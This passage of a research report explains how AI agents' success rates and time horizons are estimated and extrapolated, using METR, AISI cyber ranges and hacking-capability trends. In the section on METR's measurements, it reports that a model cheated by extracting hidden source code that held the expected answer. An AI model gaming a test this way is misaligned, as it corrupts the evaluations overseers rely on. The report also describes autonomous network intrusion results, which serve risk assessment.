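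Multiplying the success rates can also underestimate an agent's chance of passing every milestone when the same hidden factor affects them all. If one target in ten is so badly configured that the agent always passes both of two milestones, and it always fails both on the other nine, its success rate is 10% at each milestone. Multiplication gives a 1% chance of passing both, but the true chance is 10%.

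### Estimating success rates that are too low to see

If an agent succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, testers will need 10,000 attempts on average to see one success. In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two shortcuts. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) explains and tests them.

In the milestone method, testers divide the task into milestones that the agent must reach in a fixed order. They start the agent at each milestone as though it had already completed the earlier ones, using either a solution written by a person or the agent's own work from a successful attempt. They then multiply the success rates:

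P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

Here P(M₂ | M₁) is the probability of reaching the second milestone from the first. If an agent has a 10% chance of passing each of four milestones in turn, its chance of completing the task is one in 10,000. Testers could estimate this reasonably well with 100 short runs at each milestone, for a total of 400, instead of tens of thousands of long runs.

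Phuong and colleagues' other method, expert best-of-N, is for tasks that the agent can't complete even with milestones. At every step, the model generates N possible next actions, and the testers rank them by the model's own probabilities, with the most likely first. An expert goes down the list and picks the first action that would make progress. If that action is number i on the list, the testers assume that the model had a 1/(i(i + 1)) chance of getting through the step alone. This is 1/2 for the first action, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. They multiply these chances over all the steps to estimate the model's chance of completing the whole task alone.

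Højmark and Pimpale's team checked both methods on tasks that agents completed often enough for the team to measure the true success rate. Most of the tasks came from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, and involved running code and solving problems in logic and mathematics. The agents ran on GPT-4o, or on GPT-3.5 Turbo for the easier tasks. To test the milestone method, the team ran the agents 100 times on each of ten complete tasks and 100 times on each milestone.

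The milestone method worked well when a complete attempt counted as successful only if the agent had reached every milestone in the right order. The true success rate fell outside the estimate's margin of error for only one task. But when every attempt that ended with the right answer counted, the estimates were consistently too low, because agents were reaching the answer by routes that the milestones didn't include. The true rate then fell outside the margin for seven of the ten tasks.

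Højmark and colleagues deliberately chose tasks whose steps depend closely on one another, which should have favoured the milestone method. They expect it to do worse on complex work such as debugging a large program, where there are several sensible places to start. It would presumably also do worse on attacks on a network with more than one way in.

Expert best-of-N gave estimates that were too low for every task and had little relation to the true success rates. Much of this error comes from the formula. If every action the model suggests would make progress, the expert always picks the first, but the method still gives the agent only a one-in-two chance of completing that step. Over ten such steps, an agent that would always have succeeded gets an estimated success rate of one in 1,024.

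Both methods therefore err in the more dangerous direction. The experiments were small and the models are now old, but the errors come from the methods' assumptions, so better models won't remove them. Milestones remain useful for finding where an agent gets stuck, but for estimating its success rate, Højmark and colleagues suggest adapting methods scientists already use to study rare events.

Sometimes an agent fails every run at every milestone. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this a clean sheet and calculate how much reassurance it gives. Suppose an agent fails ten runs at each of four milestones, and a developer wants 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the task is at most 1%. If each failure sends the agent back to the start, the clean sheet gives that confidence for an attacker who makes up to 169 tries, counting each try at a milestone separately. If the agent keeps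 its progress after a failure, the limit is only ten tries.

Even these numbers depend on the assumption that the agent can't skip a milestone or find another route, yet agents in Højmark's experiments did reach answers by other routes. The calculation also requires that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in a real attack than it was from the testers' prepared starting point, which the test can't confirm. Forty short runs without a success are therefore decent evidence about a brief attack along one known route, but weak evidence about a long campaign with several routes open.

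### Do sudden jumps come from the scoring?

Before researchers had many agents to test, they were already debating emergence, the seemingly abrupt appearance of some abilities in larger language models. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from how researchers had scored the tests.

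Schaeffer and colleagues used arithmetic as one example. If an answer counts only when every digit is right, a model that steadily gets better at each digit will score near zero for a long time and then improve quickly, for the same reason as the agent in the 32-step task. When they scored the answers by how much of each was wrong, the sudden jump became a fairly steady improvement. Højmark and colleagues think that small reductions in an agent's error rate can produce apparent jumps in the same way.

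This explains well how scores can jump without a jump in ability, but it is less reassuring about harm, because many harms are all-or-nothing. An attacker who completes 31 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones has not reached the data they are trying to steal. The danger to the company can therefore rise abruptly even if the agent's partial scores rise gradually.

A smooth curve drawn after a jump in an agent's success rate doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the jump. A forecaster would have needed to choose the right steps to score and to know how fast the agent's reliability on them would improve. Where the curve is steep, a small error in expected reliability causes a large error in the predicted success rate. If a forecaster expected 95% reliability per step and the agent reached 98%, they would have predicted that it would finish 19% of its attempts, when it actually finished 52%.

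The scoring argument also can't rule out that a model has learned to do something its predecessors could not do at all. If a task has one step that no model can complete, partial scores on the other steps may improve smoothly for years without showing when models will be able to complete that step.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI made The Last Ones because a real attack requires an agent to combine skills over many hours, and hacking puzzles test those skills one at a time. AISI estimates that a human expert would take about 20 hours to complete the range. Agents start with access to the network, and AISI planted a route through it.

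Before April 2026, no model had finished the range. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the best earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of 16 steps over ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens for each. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, finished the range in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

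The average for Mythos Preview includes the three attempts that completed all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18 steps. Someone who looked only at those seven would have seen it get about two steps further than Opus 4.6.

These results roughly match the simple arithmetic. An agent that averages 16 steps because of scattered errors should finish about 22% of its attempts, and would fail all ten attempts a little under 10% of the time. An agent that averages 22 steps should finish about 46%, and would finish three or fewer out of ten about a quarter of the time. Both models did slightly worse than this, perhaps by chance or perhaps because some of the later steps are harder. The comparison is rough because real agents can retry a step, and their attempts often end when they run out of tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished The Last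 Ones with a budget under 30 million tokens, so a test with a limit of 10 million would have shown no completions.

Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, AISI's other range at the time, which simulates an attack on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the office IT part of the network, so AISI pointed out that the failure didn't necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

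AISI then tested a newer checkpoint of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint, which got through Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, also finished The Last Ones in six of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten. Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer checkpoint was really twice as reliable on The Last Ones. Its success on Cooling Tower is more informative because it shows that a developer can overcome an obstacle with more work on the same model, a change that a forecaster who waits for a model with a new name may miss.

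### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range called Zero Energy, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research and follows many standard defensive practices. Above all, AISI did not plant a route for an attacker to follow. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, gives the results for three OpenAI models. The times and costs below come from Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

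| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A fault in AISI's infrastructure cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes out of twelve imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% under these conditions. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol in July, so the best result among its models on this kind of test went from no successes to twelve out of twelve within about four months.

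The task was easier than AISI had intended because a mistake in the network setup gave the agents too much access to internal systems at the start. They still had no login details, but in effect they began like an attacker who already had a foothold in the company. AISI had built the range to test whether an agent could get in from outside as well as move around once inside, and these runs can't separate the two. The next version will test them separately, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

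The mistake matters less for comparing the models, because the fault was in the range itself and GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same opening. It still failed, but AISI notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

Zero Energy had automated security software but no people or AI systems watching for intruders and responding to them. AISI also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Zorz adds that the computers lacked the latest security updates, one protective feature was off for technical reasons, and the agents had a single narrow goal. The network was also smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the agents less to search but also fewer ways in. The results are good evidence that these models can find their own way through a fairly secure network when nobody is trying to stop them, but they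 don't show whether the models could avoid detection.

Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra separately and was more cautious. It concludes in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The two organisations used different targets, and the setup error may account for part of their disagreement.

### What could a forecaster have predicted?

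By early 2026, a forecaster had good reason to expect that some model would soon finish The Last Ones. Opus 4.6 was getting halfway, or 16 steps, on average, and AISI found that models kept making progress as their token budgets grew. But the average doesn't show whether its attempts were ending in different places or all at the same obstacle. Even a small improvement would probably have been enough if they were ending in different places, but if they were all ending at the same obstacle, the forecaster would have needed to know what it was and whether models were getting better at it.

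Knowing where Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower helped in judging how long the obstacle would last. The model got stuck on an ordinary computer network, and it had sometimes taken over a network of that sort on The Last Ones, so the obstacle was unlikely to last long. The failure gave almost no evidence about the industrial section, which the model hadn't reached.

The partial scores were much less useful for predicting Zero Energy. An agent can do well on The Last Ones by finding and following a route that the designers put there, but in Zero Energy it had to discover a route that nobody had planned. AISI found that both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. It hadn't seen agents do this in its earlier ranges, so those ranges couldn't show how close earlier models were to doing it. AISI also says that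 Zero Energy is significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't quantify the difference, so there was no common scale for extrapolating the earlier scores.

Scores on individual skills would have given a better hint, though an ambiguous one. In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at 94% of simulated network attacks and GPT-6 Astra at 100%. They scored 85% and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 51% and 52% on avoiding detection. The gaps of 6 and 15 percentage points are much smaller than the gap between failing every attempt on Zero Energy and succeeding in every completed run, but small error rates compound over many steps. In a chain of 32 independent steps, an agent that is 94% reliable at each step would finish 14% of attempts, one that is 85% reliable would finish fewer than 1%, and one that made no errors would finish all of them.

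Irregular's tasks are not the steps of Zero Energy, so this only shows that the two sets of results are compatible. Before GPT-6 Astra came out, a forecaster could have seen that GPT-5.6 Sol was already good at most of the separate skills, so a modest improvement might have a large effect. But the same scores were also compatible with the next model being nearly perfect at every separate skill and still unable to find a route through a hardened network. GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than its predecessor at avoiding detection, which suggests that its improvement in other skills would have less effect on defended networks.

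The outcome surprised AISI, even though it had far more information than outside forecasters, including transcripts and unpublished results. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that AISI had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The remark gives no date or probability, so we can't tell how far off AISI's expectation was.

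Partial progress will also be harder to measure on ranges like Zero Energy, which have no planted route. When designers plant a route, they can list its steps in advance and count how many an agent completes. Without one, they can still record which systems an agent reached, but they don't know how many steps remain or whether the agent's route can reach the goal.

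## How are agent benchmark trends extrapolated?

AISI lacked a common scale for its cyber ranges, but METR measures its own tasks by the time a skilled person needs to do them. If the length of the tasks agents can complete keeps doubling at a steady rate, a forecaster can estimate when an agent will complete an attack that would take an expert a week, even if every agent so far has failed at it.

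### How METR measures a time horizon

The method dates from March 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current version, and Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write out the mathematics in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, with the same instructions as the agents. Typically about four people try it. The task's length, t, is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded (for one hour and four hours, this is two hours).
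2. The agent tries each task six times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the probability of success P: ln[P / (1 − P)] = α − β log₂ t. A better model has a higher α. The slope β is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task gets twice as long.
4. METR reads the time horizons off the curve. The 50% horizon is h₅₀ = 2^(α/β). The 80% horizon is h₈₀ = 2^((α − ln 4)/β), because an 80% chance means odds of four to one.
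5. METR plots the logarithm of the horizon against release date for the models that were the best of their time, and fits a straight line. This is the same as an exponential curve, h(d) = h₀ × 2^(d/T), where d is the time since the starting date and T is the doubling time.

A hypothetical model with α = 3.6 and β = 0.6, with task length measured in minutes, has a 50% time horizon of 2^6, or 64 minutes, and an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes. It should succeed at 37% of two-hour tasks, 15% of eight-hour tasks and 5% of 32-hour tasks. If it fails at an attack that would take an expert 32 hours, a forecaster learns almost nothing, because the curve already predicts that failure.

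A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an agent can work alone. METR says that when agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people. Nguyen and Fithian point out that release dates are not used to estimate the horizons. The exponential growth is a pattern in the data, and the method gives no reason why it should continue.

### Time Horizon 1.1 and later measurements

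In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR remeasured 14 models. The table gives some of the results, with a later figure for Claude Opus 4.6 from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026).

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
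|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

In March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its measurements, so its current figures for the first four models may differ slightly from these.

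The doubling time depends on which models go into the fit.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 195.8 days (162 to 223) | 196.5 days |
| From 2023 | 165.3 days (129 to 211) | 130.8 days (107 to 161) |
| From 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days |

METR gave confidence intervals only where the table shows them. It did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, so the figure of 196.5 days combines their old results with new results for later models. The original interval of 162 to 223 days is therefore a reasonable guide to the uncertainty in the 196.5-day figure.

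METR published its newest measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), using a new set of tasks, some of them far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by the news site The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The same report puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months (110 days), within the interval for the trend since 2023.

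### From a one-hour horizon to a 32-hour task

Suppose the best agent has a 50% time horizon of one hour, and a harmful task would take an expert 32 hours. The horizon has to double five times to match the task, because 2^5 = 32. In general, the wait until the horizon matches the task is T × log₂(H/h), where T is the doubling time, h is today's horizon and H is the length of the harmful task.

| Trend | Five doublings | Two doublings |
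|---|---|---|
| From 2019 (196.5 days) | 32 months | 13 months |
| From 2023 (130.8 days) | 21 months (18 to 26) | 9 months (7 to 11) |
| From 2024 (88.6 days) | 15 months | 6 months |

The last column shows how an elicitation gap changes the forecast. Suppose the testers measured a one-hour horizon, but the same model could manage four-hour tasks with a better scaffold and more tokens. A fourfold gap is two doublings, so only three are left. At the rate since 2023, the forecast date moves about 9 months earlier, which shortens the wait from 21 months to 13. At the slower rate, the date moves 13 months earlier.

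If tests understate every model's time horizon by the same factor, correcting for this raises the whole trend line but leaves the doubling time unchanged. But experiments by McFadyen and colleagues suggest that a small fixed token budget hides more of a newer model's ability than an older one's. The measured trend would then be too low and also rise too slowly, so an extrapolation would need to correct the growth rate as well as today's horizon.

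*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends METR's trend in the same way to tasks that would take a skilled person a day, a week, a month and a year of work. It estimates the uncertainty by refitting the line 10,000 times to random samples of the models. The resulting range covers variation between models but not the uncertainty from METR's choice of tasks, which can matter as much. The move to Time Horizon 1.1 alone cut the doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days, which moves the projected date for the 32-hour task nearly six months earlier.

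### Forecasting through a general ability score

Many dangerous tasks have too few test results for anyone to fit a trend over time. In 2025 Govind Pimpale, Axel Højmark and colleagues, some of whom had also tested the milestone method, studied a way round this in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. It has two steps. The first predicts a general ability score s from the release date, usually with a straight line. The second uses a logistic curve to predict success on the benchmark from the general score:

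P = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(s − c)))

Here c is the general score at which a model solves half the tasks, and k is how steeply success rises around that point. Suppose models with a general score of 140 solve 10% of a benchmark, those with 150 solve 50%, and the best score rises by 10 points a year. The curve then predicts that next year's best model, with a score of 160, will solve 90%. A straight line through the same two results would also predict 90%, but would predict 130% the year after.

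Pimpale and colleagues compared six forecasting methods by fitting them to older models' results and predicting those of newer models. They then used a two-step method to forecast how well agents would do at programming, hacking and AI research. The method measured general ability with an Elo rating, calculated from people's votes on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. To account for differences in elicitation, they made separate forecasts for agents with basic scaffolds and for the best agents anyone had built.

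*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published in December 2025, builds a general score from benchmark results instead of votes on chatbot answers, which are an odd basis for predicting break-ins. It puts each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, then finds the values that best fit all the scores at once. Two models never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models' results link their benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI publishes a score of this kind, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the index can combine many benchmarks because it does not tie ability to an outside measure such as how long tasks take humans, but this also makes its numbers harder to interpret.

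A single score also hides differences between skills. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the general index and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164, but on software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. Astra's overall lead comes partly from mathematics, which is little help in breaking into a network, so a forecaster interested in hacking should probably give the software score more weight.

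GPT-5.6 Sol scores 162 on the general index, four points below GPT-6 Astra, but it failed on Zero Energy, where Astra succeeded. A forecaster could not have predicted Astra's success with the two-step method, even knowing its general score in advance. The second step needs some models that succeed some of the time, and none of the earlier OpenAI models AISI tested had succeeded. Because their success rates were all zero, c could have been anywhere above 162.

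The first step can also go wrong if the pace of progress changes. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment of Anthropic from early November. METR estimated that the company's models had been improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, as measured by the Epoch index, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. If that pace continued, a forecast based on the older trend would predict that models take twice as long to reach any future score as they actually would. The doubling time of 3.6 months in METR's update does not show a change that large, but it covers the best models from all companies and is based on different tasks.

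### Trends in training compute

A forecaster can also start from the computing power that goes into training. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) gives a simple reason why growth in compute might lead to steady doublings of the time horizon. It starts from the same arithmetic as the 32-step attack. If an agent has a probability ε of getting each step wrong, the number of steps n that it can finish with probability q is:

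n ≈ ln(1/q) / ε

An agent's horizon is the number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of success. An agent with a 1% error rate per step has a horizon of 69 steps, and one with a 0.5% error rate has a horizon of about 138, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Error rates tend to fall as a power of training compute, and compute has been growing exponentially, so the horizon grows exponentially too.

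If this explanation is right, the trend depends on how fast companies add compute. If compute began to double half as often, the horizon would too, and the 21-month wait for the 32-hour task would become 43 months. A line fitted to release dates would not predict this slowdown.

The evidence for the explanation is moderate. Studies have found a power law between training compute and time horizon, but one had to infer some of the horizons from other benchmarks. Real agents also repair their errors, and their progress depends on training methods as well as compute. A LessWrong post, *metr time horizons now 10x year*, attributes the recent pace to companies' shift towards reinforcement learning. It calculates that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterwards. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable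 share of compute spending and can no longer expand so quickly. METR's November figure is also about tenfold a year, so it shows no slowdown yet.

### Few long tasks, and rough times for them

METR acknowledges that most of the tasks behind its original calculation took people eight hours or less. Time Horizon 1.1 has only five tasks that take 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Once a model solves most of the tasks in a suite, its estimated 50% time horizon depends on the few that remain. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is 3.6 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at the rate since 2023. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and *The Customer Is the Builder* leaves models above that length out of its fits. This avoids the noise, but it may also bias the trend downwards because it removes the models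 that improved most.

Cheating can cause even larger differences. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in its ReAct scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Metavert gives a horizon of about 11 hours if cheated runs count as failures, 71 hours if they are left out, and over 270 hours if they count as successes. The lowest and highest figures are about 20 months of progress apart. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

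The human times are uncertain too. METR timed people on only five of its 31 long tasks and used estimates for the rest. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of tasks in the whole suite had no valid human time, so METR used an expert's estimate for those.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human task times through the whole calculation. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons themselves were less certain. An error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for people's failed attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%.

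The same proportional error in every task's human time would not affect the doubling time, because it multiplies every horizon by the same amount and so shifts the trend line without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible source of such an error, that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks. If they did, METR's times for those tasks are too short for an ordinary expert, and horizons have been growing faster than the chart shows. An error of a factor of 2.3 shifts a forecast by about five months at the faster rate, so uncertain human times matter less than the choice between the three doubling times.

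METR's November update has more long tasks, but Faisal notes that most of the human completion times for these tasks are estimates. Timing several experts on a task that takes weeks would be slow and expensive, so the reliance on estimates is likely to get worse as agents improve.

### Which doubling time should a forecaster use?

METR defends the exponential curve because it fitted the models released from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line did, and better than a hyperbolic curve, which would eventually rise faster. It rejects a logistic curve, which would level off, because it has seen no sign of a slowdown and small changes in the data would move the predicted ceiling enormously. This is a good argument for an exponential over the period METR tested, but it does not settle which exponential to use, since the doubling time measured from 2024 is less than half that measured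 from 2019.

Some of the doublings may also have been easier than others. Nguyen and Fithian used the results of 26 models to estimate how hard each task was for AI, and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult than 2-minute ones. They conclude that raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was 3.5 minutes, so a trend that starts with GPT-4 includes about three of these easier doublings.

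This doesn't explain all of the recent speed. Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, already had a horizon of an hour, which is above the flat stretch. Opus 4.5 reached 5.3 hours nine months later, doubling about every 113 days. Two models with wide uncertainty intervals can't establish a trend, but they don't support the slower rate.

A doubling time depends on the slope of the logistic curve as well as on the rate of progress, as *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), a study of how well AI does tasks from the labour market, explains. In METR's formula, the 50% horizon doubles each time α rises by β, the slope. Suppose α rises by 0.2 a month, enough to raise a 50% chance of success to 55%. If β is 0.6, the horizon doubles every three months. If β is only 0.1, because long tasks are hardly harder than short ones, the horizon doubles every two weeks at the same rate of progress.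 A forecaster who compares doubling times for programming and for some harmful skill therefore needs to compare the slopes as well.

For an agent that fails today, it seems best to calculate when a later model would succeed at both the 2019 and 2023 rates, and to give more weight to the faster 2023 rate because the November measurements support it. The 2024 rate seems less suitable because it is based on the shortest record and has no published interval.

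### Half the time or almost always?

Critics ask why METR reports a 50% horizon, the length of task at which agents succeed half the time, when many jobs need near-certain success. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken tasks could ruin the result. It expects a similar trend at higher reliability because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. Even if the trend is similar, the horizon can be much shorter at higher reliability.

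In 2025, Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant risk of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would need, so its chance of success has a half-life. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) describes later analyses that replaced this model with a Weibull curve, P = exp(−(t/s)^κ), where P is the chance of success, t is the task's length in human time and s sets the time scale. Ord's constant risk is the case κ = 1. If κ is below 1, the risk of failure falls as the task goes on, and the best models have values between 0.6 and 0.9. Ord now thinks the risk falls too. The table applies the formula to a model with a 50% horizon of 10 hours.

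| κ | 99% horizon | 80% horizon | 10% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant risk) | 9 minutes | 3.2 hours | 33 hours |
| 0.9 | 5 minutes | 2.8 hours | 38 hours |
| 0.6 | 31 seconds | 1.5 hours | 74 hours |

The 99% horizon matters for a business that wants to leave an agent unsupervised, and for an agent that would be caught and shut down after one mistake. The 10% horizon is more relevant to an attacker who can easily try again, since 22 independent attempts at 10% give a 90% chance of at least one success. The 10% horizon is 3 to 7 times as long as the 50% horizon, so for such an attacker the projected date is another 7 to 12 months earlier at the faster rate.

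But repeated attempts at the same task often have the same result. METR found that, of the tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so trying again would help only with the last group. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* makes a related criticism of the Weibull curves. If tasks differ in difficulty, the risk of failure will appear to fall during a task even when it is constant within each one, because the runs that haven't yet failed are increasingly those on easy tasks. Repeated runs of the same tasks can distinguish this effect from a real fall in risk, which a curve fitted across many tasks can't do.

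### From tidy software tasks to harmful ones

METR's standard tasks are self-contained, with full instructions and a result that a program can score. METR accepts that most work isn't like this. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic checks. Other fields showed similar exponential trends, though at different levels, and METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

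For the November update, METR added tasks that require judgement. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models had still improved, since Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" and models a year earlier were clearly below it. Epoch AI also gave six models real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, although two of the models lead Epoch's general index, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

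In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google had published on how well their models do work assigned by their own staff. At an 80% success rate, the horizons in the company data were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The METR-based estimates were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. A 33-fold difference is about five doublings, enough to go from a one-hour horizon to a 32-hour one. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon had grown much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict, so adding a fixed delay to the forecast would not correct the difference.

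Naam's exact ratios are doubtful. He estimated the METR horizons from the Epoch index, which adds a second source of error. The 80% threshold also makes office work look very hard for AI. If a fifth of the requests are impossible or too vague for anyone to complete, an agent that does everything else perfectly only just reaches 80%, even on the shortest tasks. Still, these problems would have to explain a very large difference, and the METR and Epoch results agree in direction.

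How much of this applies to harmful tasks depends on the task. Hacking resembles METR's tests more than office work does, because success is clear-cut (a login either works or fails) and METR's suite already includes some cybersecurity tasks. AISI also measures time horizons for hacking directly. METR's human completion times reflect someone new to the project, so they are too long for an experienced employee but about right for an intruder in an unfamiliar network. A plan that depends on winning people's trust over several months is much closer to the work on which agents disappoint, so METR's trend is a poor guide to when agents will be able to carry out such a plan.

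Some harms don't require a long time horizon. METR says that solving a thousand one-hour problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times, because the problems don't depend on one another. Sending personalised phishing emails to a thousand people works the same way, so an agent with a short horizon can already do it if it can write one good email.

Even for hacking, a time horizon describes performance on the average task of a given length. The Last Ones, a cyber range, would take an expert about 20 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. Opus 4.6 failed all ten of its attempts at the range. With the slope of the invented model above, it should have finished about 39% of them, and the chance of ten independent failures would have been under 1%. Its true horizon may have been nearer the bottom of METR's interval, or the range may have been one of the tasks of that length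 that Opus 4.6 always failed.

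## How accurate have forecasts from weak agents been?

Researchers can now check some of the trends they fitted to earlier, weaker agents. AISI's hacking trend went out of date fastest. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks the best models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and by May two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had exceeded both trends.

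### AISI's doubling times for hacking

AISI bases these estimates on self-contained tasks that test skills such as attacking websites and reverse engineering (working out how a program works without its source code). It timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It fits an exponential curve to the time horizons of the best models, as METR does for software tasks. AISI's horizons here are for an 80% success rate, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 16 minutes.

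Every model gets the same simple scaffold and at most 2.5 million tokens per task. The cap makes models comparable over time, but it limits recent models most. Without it, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. Even with the cap, AISI is running out of tasks hard enough to test the best models. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and solved the sixth when AISI removed the cap. The results therefore show that both models were above the trend, but not by how much.

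AISI wrote that its curve "is not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". Anyone who used it as a prediction would have been badly wrong within months, because horizons grow 2.8-fold in a year if they double every 8 months, and 5.9-fold if they double every 4.7 months. AISI checked whether its February estimate of 4.7 months depended on any one model, and found that leaving out a single model moved it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But this kind of check can't detect a faster trend that begins with the next model.

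The AI safety research firm Lyptus Research made its own estimate using METR's method, with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. It found that 50% horizons doubled every 9.8 months for models since 2019 and every 5.7 months for models since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, had 50% horizons of about three hours. 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452* reports that both models were above Lyptus's two trend lines, so these trend lines were also falling behind the best models by the time they were published.

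Lyptus gave the models 2 million tokens per task. When it gave GPT-5.3 Codex 10 million, the model's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. That is 1.8 doublings, or about ten months of progress at the recent rate Lyptus found.

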